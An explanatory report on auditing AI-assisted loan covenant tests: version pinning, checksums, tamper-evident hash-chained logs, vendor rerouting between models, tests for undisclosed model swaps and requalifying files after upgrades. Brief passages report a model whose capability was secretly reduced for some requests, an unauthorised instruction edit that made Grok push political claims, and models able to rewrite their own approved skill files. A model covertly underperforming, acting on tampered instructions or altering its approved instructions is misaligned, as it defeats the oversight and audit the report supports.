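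According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several recent Claude models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and the wording that triggers the refusal can be in a skill. A bank may therefore get refusals if its covenant file tells the model to write out all its reasoning for the log. The bank can instead ask for a short explanation and the supporting evidence, like those recorded above for the office sale.

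### Pinning the version and checking the file

FilingLoop shows why a record needs the hash of the guidance as well as its name. The system rewrites its written guidance after each batch of up to 16 tasks, and the new wording applies only to later tasks. Agents with evolving guidance met 27.96% of the requirements, compared with 24.28% for agents that learned nothing between tasks. Before each task, the software freezes the guidance and stores a hash linking the task to that wording. Zhang and colleagues also save hashes from before and after each update. A reader can use the hashes to trace each result to the guidance used to produce it, but the researchers didn't test whether they would expose a dishonest employee.

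A bank's guidance changes less often, but it can change without warning. If a request to Anthropic's API doesn't name a skill version, or names "latest", it runs the newest upload. In late October 2026, Anthropic still warned that an upload by anyone in the workspace would then immediately change what production systems run.

Suppose J. Marsh uploads an experimental copy at 10:40 with the old instruction, "Use earnings as reported." At 10:42, an unpinned request to test the borrower above returns 3.36, a pass. If the log recorded only "testing-debt-covenants, latest", the auditor couldn't tell which file produced the result, because "latest" referred to a different file before the upload.

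Pinning prevents this. The bank puts the approved version's identifier in every request, and new uploads have no effect until someone changes the identifier. Anthropic's *Using Agent Skills with the API* contains several details that a bank could easily overlook:

- Each upload replaces the whole folder. If Marsh uploads only the edited SKILL.md, the new version has no definitions.md.
- Anthropic's own skills, such as the one for PDF files, have separate versions, and the bank has to pin those too.
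- Two skills in a workspace can have the same display name, so the record needs the identifier.
- Deleting a skill deletes every version of it. The earlier test release of the service refused to delete a skill that still had versions, and a bank that relied on that refusal now needs its own safeguard.

The bank should therefore keep the approved files in its own version control system, where a deletion at the vendor can't touch them.

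The bank also has to compute the checksums itself. Anthropic's *Versions* lists the fields for a skill version, which include an identifier, a creation time, a name and a description, but no checksum or record of who uploaded it. The bank can download the version as a zip archive, but it should unpack the archive before comparing the files with the approved copy, because two archives of identical files can have different checksums if they contain different dates.

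After that check, the bank still relies on Anthropic to serve the version it names, because the checksum shows only which files Anthropic returned for download.

### How a log can be incomplete or altered

As of late October, Anthropic still didn't provide usage analytics through its Skills API, so a bank that wants to know how many covenant tests used a given version of a skill has to log every request itself. The log should distinguish the skills the bank's software made available from the ones the model opened.

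Some requests will still go unrecorded, perhaps because an analyst used a different application or the logging service was down. The bank can roughly check for gaps by comparing its records with the vendor's bill. If the records for November add up to 40 million tokens and the bill is for 46 million, some requests are probably missing.

People can also alter a log. Ojewale and colleagues protect theirs with a hash chain, in which each record's hash depends on the one before:

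hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

H is a standard hash function. If someone changes record 4,117 from "pass" to "breach", that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 4,118. The auditor can find the mismatch by recalculating the chain from the beginning.

The chain offers weaker protection if one person controls the whole log. That person could change record 4,117 and recalculate every hash after it, or delete the last fifty records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The bank can guard against both by sending the latest hash to someone outside the team each evening. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services and cryptographic signatures for stronger protection.

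The system built by Ojewale and colleagues records approvals in the same chain as technical events, and a compliance officer can add one without touching any code. A bank could then require an approval record before its software accepts a new pinned version. The chain shows the order of events, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show that one event caused another.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

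On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change violated company policy and bypassed xAI's existing review process for instructions. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

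The instructions were ordinary text. That did not prevent the change, but within two days xAI could identify when the edit was made and what the bot had been told to do. If the change had been made by fine-tuning, there would have been no such line of text to find.

Users noticed the Grok edit because the replies were strange. If a covenant file went back to using reported earnings, only a few more borrowers would pass, and it might be months before anyone noticed. A bank therefore can't wait for complaints, and its software should compare the installed file's checksum with the approved one every day and raise an alarm if they differ.

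### When the vendor sends a request to another model

The record has separate lines for the model requested and the model that answered because the two can differ. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some requests sent to Fable 5. These were requests that safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic said this would happen in less than 5% of sessions and promised to inform users each time.

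One safeguard worked differently at launch. If a request seemed to involve cutting-edge AI development, Fable 5 itself answered, but Anthropic deliberately reduced the model's effectiveness without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason.

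A loan review would have been unlikely to trigger that safeguard. The episode still matters to auditors because they could not have detected it from a log of model names. The requested model had answered, and only the quality of its answer had changed.

The API now discloses rerouting, but the bank's software has to read the right fields. As of November 2026, the API by default returns a refusal for a flagged request instead of sending it to another model. It marks the refusal as a successful response, so a log that counts only errors will miss it. A customer can ask the API to retry refused requests on a fallback model. The response then names the model that answered, and a list of attempts shows which models Anthropic tried.

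For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those responses don't contain the usual marker of a switch, because no model refused those messages. Software that searches only for the marker will undercount responses from the second model. The model name and the list of attempts are still correct.

Programs built on the API can record the switch in other places, where it is easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry instead of the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find which model had done each task. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, handles this well by storing the requested model and the model that served the request in separate fields.

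Hospitals are more likely than banks to have this problem. Anthropic still sends Fable requests it considers dual-use to Opus 5, including some on toxicology and virology. In its own apps, the checks also cover files and search results, so Anthropic warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a switch. A note about a poisoned patient could conceivably trigger one. A hospital can avoid getting output from an unexpected model by leaving fallback off in the API, or by naming a fallback model it has already tested with its files.

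### Testing for a swap the vendor doesn't disclose

The vendor's software writes the model name in a response, so a customer who wants independent evidence of which model answered has to look for it in the answers themselves.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. They collect many answers to the same prompts from both, then measure whether the two sets differ by more than chance. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the alterations they tried, at a false alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. That doesn't prove fraud, since a service might compress a model to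 save memory or have a faulty setup.

These error rates are awkward for routine monitoring. If the bank ran the test once a month and nothing ever changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

and a real alteration would escape any single test about 23% of the time. A second test the next month would help if the alteration persisted.

The bigger difficulty for a bank is that the test requires a trusted copy of the model, and no customer has one of Claude or GPT. The bank could instead save several hundred answers on the day it approves the system and compare later answers with them. This might show that the model has changed since approval, but not that it was the advertised model to begin with.

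In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that methods based only on text struggled to detect subtle model changes and providers that replace the model in only some requests. Methods that use log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, did better, but many services don't return these scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, using requests for a single output token.

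Even a perfect test of this kind describes the service only during the test, so it can't establish which weights produced the verdict on borrower 5512 at 10:42 on December 1. Cai and colleagues discuss a possible remedy in which secure hardware signs a statement of what it is running. The vendor would have to install that hardware and let customers check the signatures. Without such signatures, the auditor should treat the model line in the record as the vendor's unverified claim.

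### How long to keep the record, and what to leave out

Broker-dealers must keep their communications for at least three years. A US lender must generally keep a consumer's credit application and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, firms using these systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

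It is often unclear whether an AI output counts as a record. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, a discussion among lawyers and a compliance specialist, conclude that it depends on how the output is used. A financial firm has to treat a chatbot's messages to the public as communications, and output that documents a compliance process may well be a record. A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be. The hospital in the earlier example would still want to keep such drafts, because they are its only evidence of what the assistant left out.

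For a covenant test, a sensible minimum retention period is the life of the loan plus the period in which the borrower could sue. The bank can't rely on its vendor to keep records that long. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days for safety purposes, then deletes it in almost all cases. Even 30 days may be too long for a law firm whose clients expect the vendor to keep nothing. Such a firm may also have a problem with Skills, which Anthropic's zero-data-retention agreements don't cover.

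A complete log is also a security risk. It can contain every patient note or set of unpublished accounts that passed through the system, so a thief would need to break into only one place to get them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to the full text in a store that fewer people can open. They also suggest logging who reads the evidence.

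Hashing alone doesn't hide short or predictable data. If a hospital's log contains the hash of a ten-digit patient number, an attacker can hash all ten billion possibilities and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation and storing the key apart from the log.

Keeping the full text outside the chain also lets a hospital delete it. If a patient's notes were inside record 4,117, removing them would break every later link. If the record contains only a keyed hash of the notes, the hospital can delete them when the retention period ends and the chain will still verify. An auditor could then confirm that the request took place and who signed off on the result, but could no longer check whether the result was right.

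## Requalifying the system when the vendor changes the model

The record for borrower 5512 shows that three reviewers approved the covenant file on March 3, 2026, but the model that ran it on December 1 was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic hadn't yet released in March. The bank must have changed models in between, and the record contains no evidence that anyone tested the file on the new one. An auditor should notice the missing requalification, which means testing and approving a system again after its model or files have changed.

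### How much notice vendors give

A bank can pin its requests to one named model, but only while the vendor keeps that model running. The main vendors have different rules for ending a model:

- According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. After that, requests to the model fail.
- OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants. It may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice.
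- Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, among others, through its own cloud. As of May 2026, it set the retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead. It sent a notice at least 60 days before that date and granted no extensions.
- Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched since September 7, 2026 have a notice period of six months, and the rest have 45 days.
- Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old model a month before that date.

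OpenAI doesn't always give its six months' notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, three months later. Anthropic gave customers of Claude Opus 4.5 exactly 60 days, from November 23 to January 22. It had said it wouldn't retire Claude Haiku 4.5 before October 15, 2026. That date has passed, so a notice could come at any time.

A pinned model name can also keep working after the vendor replaces the model behind it. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 it was routing every API request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that pinned the name in August would have been using a different model eight weeks later, with no error message. In September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5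 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices.

When Microsoft retires a model, many of its customers can choose between an automatic upgrade and having the service stop working on the retirement date. Stopping is probably safer for a covenant tool, because a credit officer can calculate ratios by hand for a week, whereas an automatic upgrade could introduce errors that go unnoticed and uncorrected.

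Pinning a model version gives users time to test, but the model will still change. Claude Opus 4.5 will retire less than 15 months after its release. A bank that tests a five-year loan every quarter would need about four models with that lifespan over the term of the loan.

### Whether a file works on the next model

The bank owns its skill file and can keep the wording unchanged indefinitely, but that wording may not work as well on a new model. Yim and colleagues criticize fine-tuning because the expertise it produces is tied to one model, but in their own transfer test the ASDA files didn't transfer well either.

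Researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the files that a teacher model had written to correct the older Haiku 3.5's mistakes. They compared Haiku 4.5's scores using these files with its scores using no files and using files written to correct its own mistakes. The test had 300 arithmetic questions, 139 multiple-choice and 161 open-ended.

| Files given to Haiku 4.5 | Correct answers | Change in multiple-choice | Change in open-ended |
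|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 (64.67%) | | |
| Made for Haiku 4.5 | 209 (69.67%) | +11 | +4 |
| Made for Haiku 3.5 | 187 (62.33%) | +3 | −10 |

With its predecessor's files, the newer model got seven fewer questions right than with no files. That is weak evidence of harm, because almost any change to a model's instructions turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The gap of 22 questions between the two sets of files is harder to attribute to chance. The loss also occurred only on open-ended questions, where the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. Covenant tests are open-ended in the same way.

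Yim and colleagues conclude that a firm should generate new files for each model it uses, and that old files can limit a stronger model by carrying over a weaker model's blind spots. They tested only one pair of models from one vendor, and other researchers report the opposite result.

Microsoft's *SkillOpt* describes a method that improves a skill file through small edits, keeping an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. Microsoft reports that the finished files still helped with larger or smaller models, in another harness, and on a related mathematics benchmark. The most striking result is poor evidence about a change of model because it involved a change of harness. A spreadsheet file developed in OpenAI's Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8. Yim and colleagues say that strong transfer between models and to unfamiliar kinds of task was reported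 for another system, Trace2Skill.

Several differences could explain the conflicting results. ASDA builds its files only from questions that one model got wrong, so they mostly address that model's weaknesses. SkillOpt also learns from a model's successes, and Trace2Skill looks for patterns that recur across many tasks, which should produce more general advice. SkillOpt's files are short, with a median of about 920 tokens, whereas ASDA loads every file for a whole subfield at once. A system that starts with a score of 22.1 also has far more to gain from any sensible instruction than one that already gets 65% right.

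The two sides also measure transfer differently. Microsoft counts a file as transferring if it beats having no file. A file could pass that test and still be much worse than one made for the new model, and ASDA's files failed that second comparison most clearly. Nobody appears to have tested both kinds of file on the same model upgrade, so these explanations remain guesses.

For the covenant file, the source of each line probably matters most. "Use earnings as reported, minus any one-off gains" comes from the credit committee, and a better model still needs it. Suppose the author also added "Write out the subtraction twice before running the script" because an older model kept dropping digits. The new model may not need that line, and keeping it could make the answer worse.

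### When the vendor advises customers to cut their files

Anthropic has found the same problem in instruction files, or "skills", written for its older models. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that these skills are often "too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and "can degrade output quality". It advises customers to consider removing old instructions where the model does better without them.

Anthropic followed similar advice itself. In its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), an employee reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, the old instructions told the model to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. The replacement is "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", followed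 by a few words on what to match.

The evidence concerns programming, and it depends on what the evaluations covered. Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the harm done by April's word limit. A bank therefore has no reason to assume it could safely cut 80% of a covenant file.

An auditor at a regulated firm can't check Anthropic's new instruction about comments as easily as "one short line", because the new instruction relies on the model's judgment. The equivalent in the covenant file would be "Use the measure of earnings that a careful lender would use". A strong model might follow that well, but a credit officer couldn't compare it with the bank's policy, and nobody could tell from reading it whether one-off gains count.

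Anthropic accepts, as an exception, that skills may need tight constraints in "highly important areas". It also recommends using skills for knowledge and practices particular to a team. Both points favor keeping the bank's definition of earnings. Worked examples are a harder case because they help reviewers but, according to Anthropic, can narrow what its newest models try when using tools. The bank could move the example from the file to the review notes as a test case.

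Two features that Anthropic presents as conveniences could invalidate an approval by changing approved skills. Claude Code has a command that trims skills to a suitable size, and the Fable 5 guide says the model is good at updating skills as it works. The bank should give the model read-only access to the approved folder and treat any suggested edit as a draft for review.

### Experience with moving prompts and notes

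An upgrade can also require more instructions. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the model changes at Tursio, a business search tool that turns questions into database queries. The company built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI withdrew that model. It then had to move to GPT-4.1 after OpenAI gave three months' notice.

The company's original prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some failures were subtle. When asked about "the last three months", GPT-4.1 left out the step that sorted the results, and it sometimes shortened a column's name so that it no longer matched the database. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor and inferred less of what was left unstated. The company rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and more examples, after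 which GPT-4.1 passed every test.

In a tool that runs thousands of queries a day, a 2-point drop could mean dozens of new errors daily. The perfect scores, however, are partly a product of the method. The company had adjusted the old prompts until they passed those tests on the old model, so a new model could only match the score or lower it. The company then repaired the prompts using failures from the same tests. A separate set of questions would have given a fairer estimate of how well the new prompts worked.

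Tursio now has a test set for future model changes, with 110 questions from real customer workloads at three levels of difficulty. The hard ones include requests that leave something implied. When a new model arrives, the company runs these questions first, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes. It then reruns its older tests. A bank that copied this procedure would still need some unseen cases at the end, because the prompts will have been revised to pass the known ones.

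Firms may also have to move the old model's notes to the new one. A covenant assistant might record that a borrower's agreement counts one-off gains as earnings, and its successor would then rely on that note. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested such transfers between two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model read 48 invented histories and stored the facts both as free-form notes and as entries with fixed fields. Both models then answered 160 questions about each history from their own store and from the other's.

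| Model answering | Its own notes | The other model's notes | Its own fixed fields | The other model's fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Changing which model wrote the fixed fields made almost no difference. With notes, Llama gained 9.9 points when it read Qwen's instead of its own, while Qwen lost 13.3 points when it read Llama's. These changes average to a loss of less than 2 points, which would hide the problem from a bank that switched from Llama to Qwen and kept its old notes.

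Most of the notes' errors came from facts that the writer left out, so asking a model to rewrite the inherited notes didn't help much. In all 48 histories, the rewritten notes gave the new model less than 90% of the accuracy it got from its own notes. When Qwen also had the original history, it reached that level in 34 of the 48. Llama never did, because it ran out of space before finishing.

The percentages don't apply to a covenant tool, because the fixed fields suited these invented facts unusually well and skill files contain instructions instead of memories. As simple precautions, the bank can still store facts about borrowers in fixed fields, such as "Agreement's definition of earnings", and keep the documents used to make any note or file.

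Goyal and Ray found another fault that produces no error message. Many systems find relevant documents with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can search for similar passages. Upgrading that model and converting every passage raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%, but converting only half of them raised it to just 47.5%, because the two models' numbers aren't comparable. So a bank that upgrades the embedding model for its policy library should convert the whole library before switching over.

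### What happens to the approval

The March approval covered the instruction file's text, which the bank had tested on a particular model. If neither the file nor the policy has changed, the credit officer's comparison of the two still holds, but the test results don't apply to the new model. The bank needs to test the file again before it can claim that the approved file works. A medical device maker would also have to check whether its change control plan covers a new base model.

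Deleting lines from the instruction file reopens its review, because somebody has to decide whether each line was policy or only a workaround for the old model. This is much easier if the author recorded the policy paragraph behind each instruction when first submitting the file. A line with a paragraph number should stay unless the credit officer agrees to move it into code. If no paragraph is recorded, the line is a candidate for deletion, although it may be an unwritten rule that nobody had traced to its source.

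Regenerating the files is the most disruptive option for reviewers. If a run produces 20 files, and three reviewers each spend half an hour on every file, the bank needs 30 hours of their time per upgrade. The computing is cheap, as Yim and colleagues say. For arithmetic, the two rounds of revision added $135 to the small cost of the first draft. However, the new files might differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the student model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, the teacher in the original experiment, on November 30, so a bank would have to use a different teacher.

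A method developed at the Canadian bank BMO makes smaller changes and keeps more of the earlier review. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains the skill files behind a tool for auditing mortgage documents. Each skill links to the policy clause it implements, and each revision produces a readable list of changes that a compliance officer can approve. The system redeploys improved files automatically, so a bank that wants approval before deployment has to add that step.

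ESCROW holds the base model fixed, but two of its safeguards would be just as useful in an upgrade. It keeps a pool of previously fixed cases and checks a sample of them again whenever a file changes. It also sets a minimum for each category of case:

new pass rate ≥ (1 − ε) × old pass rate

where ε is the tolerated loss. Suppose a bank has 70 cases in each of three categories. The old model passes 63 routine cases, 63 that test for invented figures and 42 unusual ones, or 168 in all. The new model passes 68, 68 and 36, or 172. The total has improved, but with a tolerance of 5% the minimum for unusual cases is 0.95 × 42 = 39.9, so the new system fails. Without the separate minimum, the bank would have accepted a tool that had become worse at its hardest loans.

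### Comparing the old and new models on the same cases

While both the old and new models are available, the bank should run them on the same cases, with and without the instruction file. As of December 5, a bank using Claude Opus 4.5 has 48 days left to do this. After that, it can compare the new model only with answers it saved from the old one.

Suppose it tests each combination on 300 borrowers whose correct ratios its credit officers have calculated, and gives every run the 3.5 limit. The invented results below show how many ratios each combination gets right.

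| | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 186 (62%) | 285 (95%) |
| New model | 246 (82%) | 273 (91%) |

If the bank tested only the new model with the file, it would see a score of 91%, which might look acceptable. But the old model scored higher with the file, even though the new model is much stronger when neither has it. The fault therefore probably lies in how the new model uses the file. The file still adds 27 correct answers, so deleting it would be a mistake. If the new model had scored 280 without the file, the file would be doing more harm than good. If the new model had done worse than the old one both with and without the file, the bank would have reason to suspect the model itself and consider a different one.

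These runs without the file do for the whole document what the deletion tests did for a single line.

The totals show only the net change. With the file, both models are right on 267 of the 300 cases and both wrong on 9. Another 18 are newly wrong, meaning the old model got them right and the new one doesn't, and 6 are newly right. The net loss is 12 cases, or 4 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two systems on the same cases, uses only the 24 that changed. If the upgrade had made the system neither better nor worse, each of these would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6 is

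p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] ÷ 2²⁴ = 0.023

where C(24, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of 24. A result this uneven would come up about 2% of the time by luck, so the decline is probably real. The same net loss would be less convincing if more cases had changed. With 36 newly wrong and 24 newly right, p would be above 0.15.

By the same test, ASDA's net loss of seven questions may not be statistically significant. Yim and colleagues report only the totals, but if 17 answers had become wrong and 10 had become right, p would be about 0.25.

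A credit officer should look at every changed case, because a p-value doesn't show what went wrong, and 18 wrong verdicts could do harm even if the p-value were high. Before that review, the bank should rerun each changed case several times on both models, because some will have changed only through ordinary variation. In the past, the bank might have reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random an answer is, to zero. Yim and colleagues did so in their experiments, but the latest version of Anthropic's API rejects that setting.

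Suppose 11 of the 18 newly wrong cases involve insurance payouts, which the new model treats as ordinary income. The credit officer can add a sentence to the definition of one-off gains, and the bank can test the edited file on borrowers the officer hasn't seen. If the other seven cases have nothing in common, the bank could accept those errors, have a person check similar loans, or keep the old model until the vendor retires it.

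The 6 cases that only the new model got right deserve as much attention. If the old model missed gains in footnotes that the new one found, the old system may have passed real borrowers who were in breach. The bank should check its past tests of borrowers for the same mistake.

Once the results are acceptable, the reviewers can approve the combination. The new approval should name the file's version and checksum, the model's identifier and the harness, and attach the list of changed cases with the decision on each. No one should change the model name in the bank's software before this approval. The 1,200 runs would cost about $180 at the earlier pilot's rate of 15 cents a run, and more with long accounts.

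### Repeating a fine-tune instead

A bank can't move its fine-tuning to a new base model. It has to train again on a new model that customers are allowed to tune. If no such model is available, the bank can only use the old one until the vendor shuts it down, and the shutdown date depends on where the bank did the training. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to keep running those trained in its cloud until October 14, 2027.

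If a suitable model exists, training it is the quick part. The bank already has its fifty loan reviews, and these may stay useful longer than ASDA's files because analysts wrote them to show good work rather than to correct one model's mistakes.

The two methods differ in their testing. The bank would compare the old and new tuned models on the same 300 borrowers, and also run the new base model to see what the training contributed. This is much the same work as testing an instruction file, but after training the bank also has to repeat its checks on unrelated and harmful requests.

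A tuned model also takes longer to repair than a skill file. If the new tuned model mishandles insurance payouts, the bank has to find or write more examples, train again and repeat all the tests. With a skill file, the credit officer can change one sentence, another officer can read the change, and the bank can limit the new tests mostly to covenant requests.

| What the bank does after an upgrade | What people must review again | What must be tested again |
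|---|---|---|
| Keeps the file unchanged | Every changed case | Covenant requests, with and without the file |
| Cuts or edits lines | The edited lines, their links to policy, and every changed case | The same, with unseen borrowers for the final version |
| Regenerates the files | Every new file in full, and every changed case | The same, plus conflicts between the new files |
| Repeats the fine-tune | Any new training examples, and every changed case | Covenant requests, plus unrelated and harmful requests |

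Every row requires cases with known answers, and ASDA needs the same cases to write new files. A bank that has already marked 300 sets of accounts can start its comparison the day after a notice arrives, while one that hasn't could spend much of Anthropic's 60-day notice period collecting accounts and finding the one-off gains in them.
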